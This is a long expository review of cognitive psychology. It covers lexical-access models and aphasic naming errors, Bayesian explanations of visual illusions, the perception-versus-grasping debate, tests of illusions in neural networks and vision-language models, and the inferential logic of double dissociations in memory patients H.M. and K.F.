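For each patient, the six proportions add up to 100 per cent, so the model's two parameters have to account for five independent numbers. The model cannot match every possible pattern, and a few patients fall outside its range. The fit is therefore some support for the continuity thesis, but it is much weaker evidence for feedback. In the example above, the model predicted about twice as many formal and mixed errors as the patient made, yet by the researchers' measure the fit was better than average. These errors are so rare that they hardly affect the overall score. With 175 pictures, 3 per cent is about five errors and 1 per cent is about two. To support feedback, the model would have to fit better than a similar one without it, and the figure of 94.5 per cent involves no such comparison.

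Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, had already made a similar criticism of the 1997 version, which assumed that damage affects the whole network. They found that the model fitted the patients' data poorly, and argued that the conclusions drawn from it would not follow even if it had fitted well.

Different kinds of damage can also produce the same errors. A patient may fail to retrieve the *k* of "cat" because the connections to it are too weak or because its activation decays too fast. Naming errors alone hardly distinguish these possibilities. Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, tried to separate them by making patients wait either one or five seconds before answering. The longer wait should help if the connections are weak, because activation can build up, and hurt if decay is fast. Of 27 patients,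 three did significantly better after the longer wait and three did significantly worse. One patient fell from 77 to 53 per cent correct, and another rose from 57 to 73. Chance alone would produce one or two such changes in 27 comparisons, so there probably are two kinds of impairment. But most patients showed no clear change, and a low *s* or *p* from an ordinary naming test could reflect either kind.

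### How much feedback the errors require

*Discreteness and interactivity in spoken word production* (Rapp and Goldrick, 2000) compared five theories, which fitting a single model cannot do. The theories ranged from strictly separate stages to extensive feedback, and the paper tested which of them could produce the errors of particular patients. Two of the patients were especially informative because they made similar errors for different reasons.

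After a stroke, PW named 72 per cent of pictures correctly. Nearly all his wrong answers were semantic errors, and none was a nonword or a formal error. He seemed to know what the pictures were. He might say "lion" for a tiger and then write "tiger" correctly, and he usually noticed the spoken error at once. He also repeated words almost perfectly, so his production of phonemes was probably intact. His errors therefore probably arose when he selected the spoken word. KE made semantic errors at similar rates when speaking, writing and matching words to pictures. These tasks all depend on word meanings, so the damage was probably to the meanings themselves.

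PW's semantic errors shared 22 per cent of their phonemes with the intended words. Rapp and Goldrick paired words at random 5,000 times, and the average overlap never rose above 16.9 per cent. Words from the same category, such as animals, tend to sound slightly more alike, but the difference remained after they allowed for this. KE's errors shared only 12.4 per cent of their phonemes with the intended words, no more than expected by chance. Sounds thus appeared to affect word selection but not the activation of meanings.

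With strictly separate stages, PW should have shown no mixed-error effect. Cascading alone would not produce one either, because activated phonemes could not influence word selection. Strong feedback should have produced the effect in KE too, and should have made both patients say words like "mat" for "cat", which neither did when naming pictures. Goldrick and Rapp describe a simulation with weak feedback from phonemes to words and none from words to meanings. Noise in its word units produced more mixed errors than separate stages would, and at PW's level of accuracy fewer than 1 per cent of the errors were unrelated in meaning to the target. Noise at the level of meaning produced no mixed-error effect, as in KE.

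This result limits the two-step model more than it contradicts it. Dell had already argued, in his 1991 exchange with Levelt, that feedback is mainly between neighbouring levels and has little effect two levels up. The editor account also remains possible. Roelofs (2004), in *Comprehension-based versus production-internal feedback in planning spoken words*, replied that WEAVER++ reproduces both the lexical bias and the mixed-error effect with feedback through the comprehension system and no backward connections in its production network. PW is a difficult case for that reply, because his comprehension was nearly normal and he recognised his errors as soon as he heard them. If the same system had been checking his words before he spoke, it is unclear why so many errors went undetected.

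### Mapping the parameters onto the brain

If *s* and *p* measure separate functions, damage to different brain areas might lower each one. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, fitted the model to 103 people whose strokes had been located with brain scans. For each small cube of brain tissue, they compared the parameters of people with and without damage there. *s* and *p* were almost uncorrelated across patients (0.08). Some patients had a high *s* and a low *p*, and others had the reverse, which is a double dissociation between the parameters.

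Low values of *p* were associated with damage to the lower front part of the parietal lobe, including areas that process sensations from the body. They had little association with damage to Wernicke's area, where many researchers had expected to find the stored sounds of words. Dell and colleagues suggest that the errors that lower *p* arise after a speaker has retrieved the word's form. Patients with apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning speech movements, also tended to have a low *p*, so *p* probably reflects some problems with articulation that the model does not represent. The map supports the idea that *p* measures something distinct from *s*, but makes it less certain that *p* measures the retrieval of phonemes. It also cannot test the model's feedback, because another model whose scores ranked the patients the same way would produce much the same map.

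The interpretation of *s* is also uncertain, because the model cannot represent damage to meanings separately and would give a low *s* both to patients like KE and to patients like PW. *Brain Areas Critical for Picture Naming* (2023), a review of lesion studies, found that the available measures could not separate preparing a concept from selecting its name. The argument about where feedback stops depends on this distinction, and the evidence for the distinction so far comes from tests of what patients like KE and PW can still do.

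## Visual illusions in people and in neural networks

Slips and naming errors are irregular, so researchers need large collections of them to find a pattern. A visual illusion is an error that nearly everyone makes every time they look at a particular picture, so an experimenter can change one property of the picture and measure how much the error grows or shrinks. Psychologists have used illusions to infer what the visual system assumes about the world. They have also used illusions to infer the system's architecture, because some seem to affect what people see without affecting what they do.

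### Illusions as reasonable guesses

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, argued in the 1860s that what we see is our best guess about the world, based on our senses and past experience. In the twentieth century, the British psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses. Many different scenes could produce the same image in the eye, so vision has to rely on assumptions that usually hold. When an assumption fails, the same process produces an illusion.

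Gregory applied this to the Müller-Lyer figure. A line whose fins open outwards resembles the far corner of a room, and a line with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. If two lines form images of the same length on the retina, the more distant line must be longer. The visual system therefore makes the line that seems farther away look longer, which is a mistake on a flat page because both lines are at the same distance.

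Explanations like this are easy to invent after the fact. They are easier to test if they state the assumption exactly and predict the size of the error. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) does both for moving patterns. Faint stripes look slower than high-contrast stripes moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

The model assumes that measurements of the image contain noise and that things usually move slowly or not at all. The second assumption is the prior, which gives each velocity a probability before any evidence from the image arrives. It is a bell curve centred on zero, with a width of σp. The likelihood measures how well each velocity fits the changes in the image. For a pattern moving along a single line, it is also a bell curve, centred on the measured speed v, with a width of σL. Multiplying the two curves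 gives a new curve, and its peak is the estimated speed:

v* = v × σp² / (σp² + σL²)

The estimate is always slower than v, and the gap grows as σL grows. The model measures motion from changes in brightness. In a faint pattern these changes are small compared with the noise, so a wider range of speeds fits them. Halving the contrast doubles σL. Suppose that a pattern moves at 10 degrees of visual angle per second, that σp is 6, and that σL is 2 at full contrast:

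| Contrast | σL | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| full | 2 | 9.0 |
| half | 4 | 6.9 |
| quarter | 8 | 3.6 |

The same calculation, applied in two dimensions, explains another illusion. When a narrow, tilted rhombus slides horizontally, people see horizontal motion at high contrast but diagonal motion at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts. A moving edge reveals only the motion at right angles to itself, so each side of the rhombus is compatible with many velocities. Only the true velocity fits all the sides exactly. In a narrow rhombus the sides are nearly parallel, so a slower, diagonal velocity fits them almost as well, and at low contrast the prior for slow speeds outweighs the small difference in fit.

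Suppose the rhombus is tilted at 45 degrees and its sides differ in orientation by 10 degrees. If we leave out the corners and use one setting of the noise, the model's estimate is 3.5 degrees from the horizontal at high contrast and 41 degrees from it at a tenth of that contrast. If the sides differ by 80 degrees, the low-contrast estimate is 2 degrees from the horizontal.

The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to σp. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment and compared the results with six published sets of measurements and with their own data on the rhombus. The model reproduced the general pattern each time, and no setting could make it more accurate for narrow rhombuses than for fat ones. It predicted the exact speeds that people report for faint stripes less well, until other researchers added each observer's measured response to contrast.

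Earlier researchers had explained some effects of contrast by proposing two mechanisms, one that follows the ends of lines at high contrast and another that follows the lines themselves at low contrast. In the model, a single calculation produces both results, so a change in what people see at different contrasts is not good evidence for two mechanisms. The model does not specify how the brain carries out the calculation. In a commentary, the vision scientist Geisler noted that researchers typically attribute such illusions to an imprecise neural mechanism, although a rational system might make the same errors.

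### Illusions that go against the prior

Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for their prior. In *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2005) estimated it from people's judgements of speed and found that it gives fast motion a higher probability than a bell curve would. But no preference for slow motion can explain why a faint pattern would look faster. Peter Thompson reported this effect in 1982 for stripes that pass a point more than eight times a second. He later failed to reproduce it with a stricter method, and Weiss and colleagues set it aside, but Thompson and two colleagues reported it again in 2006.

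The best-known counterexample, the size-weight illusion, comes from touch. If a person lifts two boxes of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things are usually heavier, so a person who combined this expectation with the feeling in their hand should judge the larger box to be heavier.

One reply is that people notice the contrast between the weight they expected and the weight they felt. Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner weakened this explanation in 2000. After a few lifts, their participants used the right force for each object, so their movements no longer reflected a wrong expectation of its weight, but the illusion remained. Longer practice did change the illusion. In 2008, Flanagan and two colleagues had people practise for days with blocks that weighed more the smaller they were, and the illusion eventually reversed.

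Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams proposed in 2016 that people also infer density. Their model reproduces the size-weight illusion by assuming that a person considers whether the smaller object is denser than the larger one and uses the answer to judge the weights. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker had proposed a more general explanation in 2015. If the brain measures common values more precisely than rare ones, the likelihood is lopsided, and the estimate can shift away from the most common value.

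Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. A researcher who can choose the prior, the likelihood and the quantities to be inferred can fit errors in either direction. An illusion is therefore the strongest evidence for an assumption when the prior is known from other evidence, or when changing people's experience changes the illusion, as it did with Flanagan's blocks.

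### Seeing and grasping

Flanagan and Beltzner found a dissociation in healthy people, who misjudged the weights of objects but lifted them with the right force. A similar dissociation in a patient, D.F., led to an influential proposal about the architecture of vision. She lost the ability to recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and two colleagues reported in 1991 that she could not show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but that her hand opened to suit its width when she reached out to pick it up. Patients with optic ataxia show roughly the opposite pattern, and reach inaccurately for objects they can describe.

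Goodale and Milner proposed that vision has two streams. The ventral stream runs along the lower side of the brain and produces what we consciously see. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides action. In 2012, Thomas Schenk offered another explanation for how the patient D.F. grasped objects. She touched the block at the end of each reach, so touch might have helped her adjust her grip. When he removed this feedback, her grip no longer matched the block. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues replied that reaching for an object that is not there is not normal grasping. In 2014 they reported that her grip still followed the visible width when the object she touched was always the same size.

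Evidence from healthy people became more important because the evidence from patients was in dispute. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale asked 14 people to pick up such discs. They argued that the illusion affects how people see the disc but not how they grasp it, as the two-stream hypothesis predicts. Participants still opened their hands 1.6 millimetres wider for the disc that looked larger, but this was less than the difference they perceived.

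Supporters of the hypothesis had an explanation for this remaining effect. The hand might treat the surrounding circles as obstacles. In the usual figure the large circles stand far enough from the disc for the fingers to fit between, whereas the small circles are so close that the hand has to open around them. In 2016, Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this explanation with 144 people in four laboratories, having submitted their methods for review before collecting data. They varied the size of the circles and the gap around the disc separately, and recorded the widest opening between finger and thumb during each reach:

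| Surrounding circles | Gap around the disc | Mean opening of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| small | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| small | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| large | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| large | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

If the circles acted as obstacles, the hand should open wider for large circles with a narrow gap than for small circles with a wide gap. It opened half a millimetre less, as expected from the illusion (p = 0.008).

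The researchers also had to correct for differences between their measures of perception and grasping. People exaggerate when they show the size of a disc with finger and thumb. If they cannot see their hand, a disc 1 millimetre larger adds about 1.6 millimetres to the response. Illusory differences are exaggerated in the same way, so an uncorrected comparison makes the illusion look stronger in perception than in grasping. When grasping, people opened their hand 0.92 millimetres wider for a disc 1 millimetre larger. The difference of 1.15 millimetres between the first and last rows of the table therefore corresponds to an illusion of 1.25 millimetres, or about 4 per cent of a 30-millimetre disc. This did not differ from the effect when people chose a matching circle from a chart.

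In another test, the researchers chose two discs for each person that looked about the same size in their surroundings but differed physically by an average of 3.9 per cent. If grasping followed physical size, the hand should have opened wider for the larger disc by a corresponding amount. The actual difference in hand opening was equivalent to a 1.0 per cent difference in disc size, almost exactly what remained in the matching task.

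A common representation of size would also imply that people who show a strong illusion in grasping show a strong one in perception. The evidence for this is weaker. Five of the nine correlations between grasping and the perceptual measures were significant, but all nine were small. The planned Bayesian analysis favoured no correlation in five of the nine cases, while a revised analysis, chosen after the data were collected, favoured a correlation in five.

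Kopiske and colleagues also showed one figure at a time, whereas Aglioti and colleagues had shown two side by side. A reviewer questioned whether showing a single figure was a fair test. Kopiske and colleagues replied that comparing two figures directly makes the perceived illusion about 50 per cent larger, while the hand still grasps only one disc. With two figures, the perceptual task therefore requires a comparison that grasping does not, so a difference in results need not come from separate visual systems.

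After this experiment, the Ebbinghaus illusion no longer counts as evidence for two streams, but the streams could still exist. They could share an estimate of size, or the illusion could arise before they separate. Other illusions may also behave differently. In 2008 Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale used the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines change the apparent size of objects, and found that people opened their hands wider for the larger of two objects even when it looked smaller. Kopiske and colleagues acknowledge such results, but think that researchers have not yet checked other illusions as thoroughly for unequal task demands.

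### Networks trained only on images

Researchers have also looked for illusions in artificial networks. If a network makes the same error as people, it may process images in the same way, but the error could have other sources:

| Source of the shared error | Where it should appear | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | only in systems that have learned from descriptions of illusions | remove or reverse the part of the picture that causes the illusion and see whether the answer stays the same |
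| Shared image statistics | in networks of different designs that have learned from similar images | change the training images and see whether the error changes |
| A shared mechanism | in systems that process images through the same steps | compare internal activity, the effects of damage, and the effects of small changes to the picture |

A network that has never learned from text cannot have memorised a description of an illusion. PredNet, one such network, predicts the next frame of a video. It is based on some theories that the brain works by constantly predicting its input. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained it on videos filmed by people walking around. They gave it the "rotating snakes", a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. Its predicted frames contained rotation in the direction that people see, which appeared to support those theories.

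In 2023, Kirubeswaran and Katherine Storrs reproduced the result with the original network, then trained ten more copies of PredNet on the same videos. The copies varied widely in whether they produced the illusion, and none predicted motion in grey versions of the picture, where people still see it. The network's response also depended mainly on contrast, whereas people's depends more on brightness. Prediction can therefore produce this illusion, but not reliably, and the differences from human perception count against a shared mechanism.

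Illusions of brightness and colour appear in a wider range of networks. Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in 2019 and 2020 that networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs shift some colours and brightnesses in the same direction as people do. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists later examples, including networks trained to rebuild images from their edges, which fill in surfaces as people do, and image generators with human-like shifts in brightness. These networks were trained for different tasks, but all learned from images. A likely explanation is that the colour of a patch in a photograph is partly predictable from its surroundings, so any system that learns this will tend to adjust the patch in the same direction.

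*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) examined the internal representations of networks that remove noise. In one test picture, two patches have the same physical colour but look different because of their surroundings. The study compared the activation that each patch produced, then ablated the channels (groups of units) that were sensitive to the illusion. This altered the network's internal representations, so these channels contribute to its processing. But shared image statistics could also explain why the illusion appears in networks of different designs. To support a shared mechanism, researchers would need to show that matching damage to the brain has matching effects.

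A network may also share some human effects and lack others. In 2021, Georgin Jacob and three colleagues tested many such effects in networks trained to recognise objects. One was the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but nearly normal when the whole face is inverted. The trained networks showed this effect and, like people, tended to confuse mirror images. They did not process three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects as people do. People also notice the overall shape of a figure before its details, and the networks showed a similar effect before training but not afterwards. A researcher who had tested only the Thatcher effect would have overestimated the similarity.

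### Vision-language models and missing illusions

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Its training data include famous illusions and explanations of them, so it could give a standard answer without measuring anything in the picture. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for this by making versions of ten well-known illusions without the trick, such as Müller-Lyer lines of obviously different lengths or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The three leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question included the words "in the following visual illusion".

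The altered pictures are informative because people find them easy. A model that resembled people should be wrong about the original and right about the altered version. Ullman thinks the models probably matched the picture to similar ones from training, so he doubts that their human-like answers to the originals came from human-like vision. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports the same tendency and attributes it to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like a famous illusion is a genuine one.

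Models differ, however. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on six illusions with yes-or-no questions. On altered versions, where the correct answer was reversed, the models averaged 24 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 66 per cent on the altered versions and 43 per cent on the originals. A system that only gave the textbook answer would have scored higher on the originals.

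Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added control pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. They gave 15 models pictures based on 27 illusions and asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two circles were the same or different. A model had to answer both correctly to score. The table shows the accuracy of three models:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Control for original | Control for altered |
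|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points between the original and altered illusions, and by 44 points between their controls. The illusion pattern therefore roughly doubled the drop. The 44-point drop cannot come from recognising the illusion, because the controls did not contain it. It might reflect a general preference for answering "same". For Claude Opus 4.1, both drops were about 40 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that different models fail for different reasons.

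Instructing GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 points, so the model could already detect at least some of the differences. The same instruction lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84 points. The instruction seems to have changed the model's bias towards one answer more than its ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

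Watanabe (2026) returned to the problem in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, this time asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 how pictures look as well as what is physically true of them. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, some in the usual form, some with the elements that cause the illusion reversed, and some without those elements. If the elements influence a model, reversing them should switch its answer to the other side, whereas a model that simply prefers to answer "top" will not change its answer.

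When asked for the physical truth, the models gave the illusory answer in 0.4 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model and whether it could reason before answering. When asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer far more often, even when the question stated the true answer. With reasoning allowed, Sonnet chose the illusory side in 85 per cent of the cases where it named a side, and its answers depended on the stimulus for 16 of the 25 illusions. This resembles how the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them.

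The models' illusory answers call for caution, because for five figures at least one model gave the illusory answer just as readily when the cause of the illusion was missing. These figures included the Kanizsa triangle, in which people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. With the rotating snakes, both models nearly always reported rotation in the pictures that people see as still. In pictures that do seem to turn, Sonnet with reasoning almost always named the right direction, while Haiku named the same direction whichever way the picture seemed to turn. Recognising the figure and responding to its details can therefore both contribute to answers about the same illusion.

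Correct answers about the physical truth are also ambiguous. The models could detect a real difference of 10 per cent, but Watanabe tested this only in pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. When those elements were present, the textbook answer was always correct, so a model could have given it from memory. Illusion figures that contain a real difference, like Ullman's, would be a better test.

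The answers about appearance have a similar problem. Watanabe notes that a model might have learned how people describe such figures, and that his data cannot distinguish this from human-like perception. Reversing the elements rules out a fixed answer, but not a learned rule such as "the disc among small circles looks larger". Testing a model on an illusion that no one had described would rule out a memorised description. If the model still made the human error, the error could come from image statistics or from a mechanism shared with people, and researchers would have to look inside the model to tell which.

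## Memory patients and what a double dissociation establishes

The dispute over illusions and grasping was partly about whether the two tasks made equal demands. The same question arises whenever a patient fails one test and passes another. Psychologists have often discussed it using two patients, H.M. and K.F., each of whom seemed to have lost a part of memory that the other kept.

### H.M. and K.F.

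Henry Molaison (1926–2008), known to researchers as H.M., had epileptic seizures from the age of ten that medication could not control. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes. Scoville and Milner described the outcome of this "frankly experimental operation" in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, a review of historical cases. His digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat immediately after hearing it, was normal. Davies gives his scores as six digits forwards and five backwards. But he recalled very little of what he had studied, and practice did not improve his learning of associations,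 according to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*.

K.F. had the opposite problem. A motorcycle accident had damaged his left parietal lobe, and Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, tested him eleven years later, when he was 28. His digit span was two at best. He did better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, although healthy people show the reverse when the digits appear only briefly:

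| Digits in the string | Correct after hearing them (of 20 strings) | Correct after seeing them (of 20 strings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |

K.F.'s short span could have come from mishearing the digits or having trouble saying them, rather than from poor memory. Warrington and Shallice tested both possibilities. They read him lists of digits at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He responded to all 20 occurrences, with one false alarm, so he was hearing the digits correctly. When he could answer by pointing to printed digits, he still got only 15 of 20 pairs right and none of the strings of three, so speech was not the main obstacle either.

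His learning was normal. He scored 14.5 on a standard test of learning word pairs, where healthy people of his age averaged 15.72. He needed seven trials to learn a list of ten spoken words, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and two months later he still remembered seven of them.

The leading models of the 1960s could not easily explain K.F.'s combination of poor short-term memory and good long-term memory. In those models, new information enters a short-term store and reaches long-term memory only from there. H.M. fits such a model, because he could have kept his short-term store but lost something else that long-term memory needs. But if the short-term store fails, new learning should fail too. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that K.F. had this pattern, Tim Shallice told her that it was "theoretically impossible".

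Losing most of his short-term store did not slow K.F.'s learning at all. A defender of the old model could reply that a store with room for one or two items is enough for learning if the items pass through it one at a time, since K.F. could repeat single words. But the defender would still have to explain why he learned no more slowly with so little of the store left. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) regarded the patient as the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that the short-term store serves as a working memory for other mental tasks. His case therefore refuted the model in which everything a person learns by ear depends on the store that digit span measures. It did not show that long-term memory needs no temporary storage of any kind, since he might have had another short-term store that span tests do not measure. Warrington and Shallice suggested a separate one for visual material.

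K.F. repeated 8 of 30 pairs of digits correctly when he heard two digits a second, and 29 of 30 when he heard one every two seconds. Other experiments had found that slower presentation helps people recall items from long-term memory but not from short-term memory. Warrington and Shallice concluded that K.F. was using his long-term memory to compensate.

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" oversimplify the contrast between the two men. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, found that H.M. could still learn motor skills and showed some perceptual learning. Amnesia may also affect memory over short intervals. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, a study of five patients, concludes that accurate short-term memory for how items are related depends on the hippocampus, which lies in the area Scoville removed.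 The dissociation is clearest between immediate memory for a few spoken items and the learning of lists and events.

### The argument from two patients to separate components

The argument from the two patients to the structure of healthy memory has several steps:

1. H.M. has a normal digit span and cannot learn new material. K.F. has a very short span and learns normally.
2. Before their injuries, both men had the same cognitive architecture for memory as other healthy people.
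3. The injuries removed or weakened parts of this architecture but added nothing and did not reorganise the rest.
4. If span and learning depended on one shared component, H.M.'s scores would mean that learning is easier to disrupt than span, and K.F.'s scores would mean the opposite.
5. One shared component is therefore a poor explanation of the two patients together.
6. If one component matters for span and another matters for learning, damage to each of them explains one of the patients.
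7. No other available explanation does better, so healthy memory probably has at least two such components.

Most criticism concerns the last four steps. The assumptions in steps 2 and 3, universality and subtractivity, raise separate problems about what damage does to a system.

### Resource artefacts

Teuber's worry that one task might be easier to disrupt than another applies to components of the mind as well as to areas of the brain. Davies quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Shallice called such a dissociation a resource artefact, because both tasks depend on the same capacity and one needs more of it.

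A performance-resource curve plots how well people do a task against how much of the capacity they have left. The usual assumption is that the curve never falls as capacity increases, so extra capacity never makes performance worse. Two tasks can still have curves of different shapes. In this invented example, performance on task I holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task II falls steadily:

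| | Capacity left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 30% | 10 | 30 |

Patients A and B have damage to the same system and differ only in how much of it they have lost. Patient A's results on their own show a single dissociation. The two patients' results together seem to show a double dissociation, since A is better at task I and B is better at task II.

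Shallice pointed out that the problem appears when the patients are compared with each other on each task. Patient A scores higher than patient B on both tasks. To rule out a single shared resource, A must do better than B on task I, and B must do better than A on task II. One resource cannot produce this cross-over, because if A does better on task I, A must have more of the resource left and so cannot do worse on task II.

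Many definitions of double dissociation instead require each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other. This is not quite enough, because the difference between the patients on a task may be due to chance. If patient B scores just above the cut-off for normal performance on task II and patient A just below it, B still counts as normal and A as impaired. The dissociation between H.M. and K.F. does not depend on such a narrow margin. H.M. could repeat six digits and K.F. about two, while K.F. learned word pairs normally and H.M. did not improve with practice.

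### Reversed association and state-trace plots

The cross-over rules out a single resource only if having more of that resource never makes performance worse. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that one process can produce the pattern of either a single or a double dissociation. They also objected that researchers usually assume each experimental variable affects only one process, which few psychologists still believed. They proposed a different test, the reversed association.

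In a reversed association, performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The conditions can be different patients, amounts of practice or types of material. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that three conditions are enough. Suppose that people get these scores:

| Condition | Task I | Task II |
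|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |

Scores on both tasks rise from condition 1 to condition 2, but from condition 2 to condition 3 the task I score rises and the task II score falls. Suppose a single process underlies both tasks and more of it improves both scores. The task I scores then imply that the process increases across conditions in the order 1, 2, 3, while the task II scores imply the order 1, 3, 2. The two orders cannot both be right. Suppose instead that more of the process raises the task I score and lowers the task II score. The task II score should then fall from condition 1 to condition 2, but it rises.

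A state-trace plot shows the same test. The researcher plots each condition as a point, with the score on task I on the horizontal axis and the score on task II on the vertical axis. If both tasks depend on a single process, and each score either always rises or always falls with it, all the points must lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Here the points are (40, 30), (60, 70) and (80, 50), so the curve would have to rise and then fall.

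Conditions 2 and 3 alone would form a cross-over, which a single process could produce by improving performance on one task while harming it on the other. Dunn and Kirsner therefore require more than Shallice does. Shallice's assumption is usually reasonable for brain damage, because losing some capacity rarely improves performance. It is less secure in experiments with healthy people, where one process, such as a greater willingness to guess, might raise one score and lower another.

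The plot uses only the order of the scores, so ten points at the top of a scale need not represent the same change in ability as ten points at the bottom. This is an advantage because, as Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) point out, false assumptions about measures can lead researchers to wrong conclusions even when their results are highly replicable.

With H.M. and K.F., healthy people could provide the third point. If each patient were even slightly below normal on his better task, the three points would form a reversed association. But both men were within the normal range on those tasks, so their small shortfalls could be due to chance. If their better scores were fully normal, a single process could still explain the results. More of it would improve span and harm learning, and healthy people would have a moderate amount, H.M. too much and K.F. too little. This is far-fetched as an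 account of brain damage, but rejecting it requires an assumption about damage, because the scores are consistent with it.

Even a reversed association supports only a limited conclusion. Dunn and Kirsner took it to show that the two processes were independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, disproved this with a counterexample. Let the first process have strength p, and let the second always have the strength −p², so that the first completely determines the second. Performance on task I is the sum of the two, p − p². If we let performance on task II simply equal p, the scores are:

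| p | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Both scores rise at first, and then the score on task I falls while the score on task II continues to rise. This is a reversed association, although neither process can change without the other. Kadlec and van Rooij would still count two processes. A researcher who wants to conclude that the processes are independent must also assume, for example, that each task depends on only one process and that any link between the processes runs in a constant direction.

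### Shared systems that come apart

Even when a double dissociation rules out a single process, it doesn't show how much the two tasks share. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater imagines two tasks that share almost all their machinery, but each also needs one tiny component of its own. Damage to either component produces a dissociation, and the two cases together can form a double dissociation as extreme as we like. It would still be wrong to conclude that the tasks have separate systems. Chater compares this to one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, even though both foods pass through the same digestive system.

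This example concerns how we describe the result. Two components can fail separately, as the argument concludes, but they may be a very small part of what each task requires. The results from the memory patients can be read the same way. Span and learning tasks both require a person to hear, recognise and say words, and we cannot tell from the dissociation how much else the tasks share.

Chater's other examples do not involve special components. An athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin may still be able to put the shot, and another with blisters from the shot may still be able to throw the javelin. Both events use the whole hand but press on different parts of it. Davies describes the general case, in which two components contribute to both tasks, but one task depends more on the first component and the other more on the second. Partial damage to each component can then produce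 a double dissociation, even one with a cross-over. Shallice's rule does not exclude this kind of explanation, because it excludes only explanations with a single resource.

Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if both depend equally on every component, because people may be able to work around a given kind of damage in one task but not in the other. Chater considers writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, both of which people normally do standing up and with their preferred hand. Someone whose preferred hand is injured can pick fruit with the other hand but can hardly write. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

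This is a real difficulty for the case of K.F., because he had eleven years before the tests to find other ways of remembering what he heard. If he learned word lists by a route that healthy people seldom use, his scores show that the route exists, but healthy people might still learn mainly through the short-term store. As Davies notes, a substitute strategy need not violate the subtractivity assumption, since a patient can use intact components in a new way. To answer the objection, a researcher would need evidence about how K.F. learned, or evidence that healthy people also learn normally when another task occupies their short-term store.

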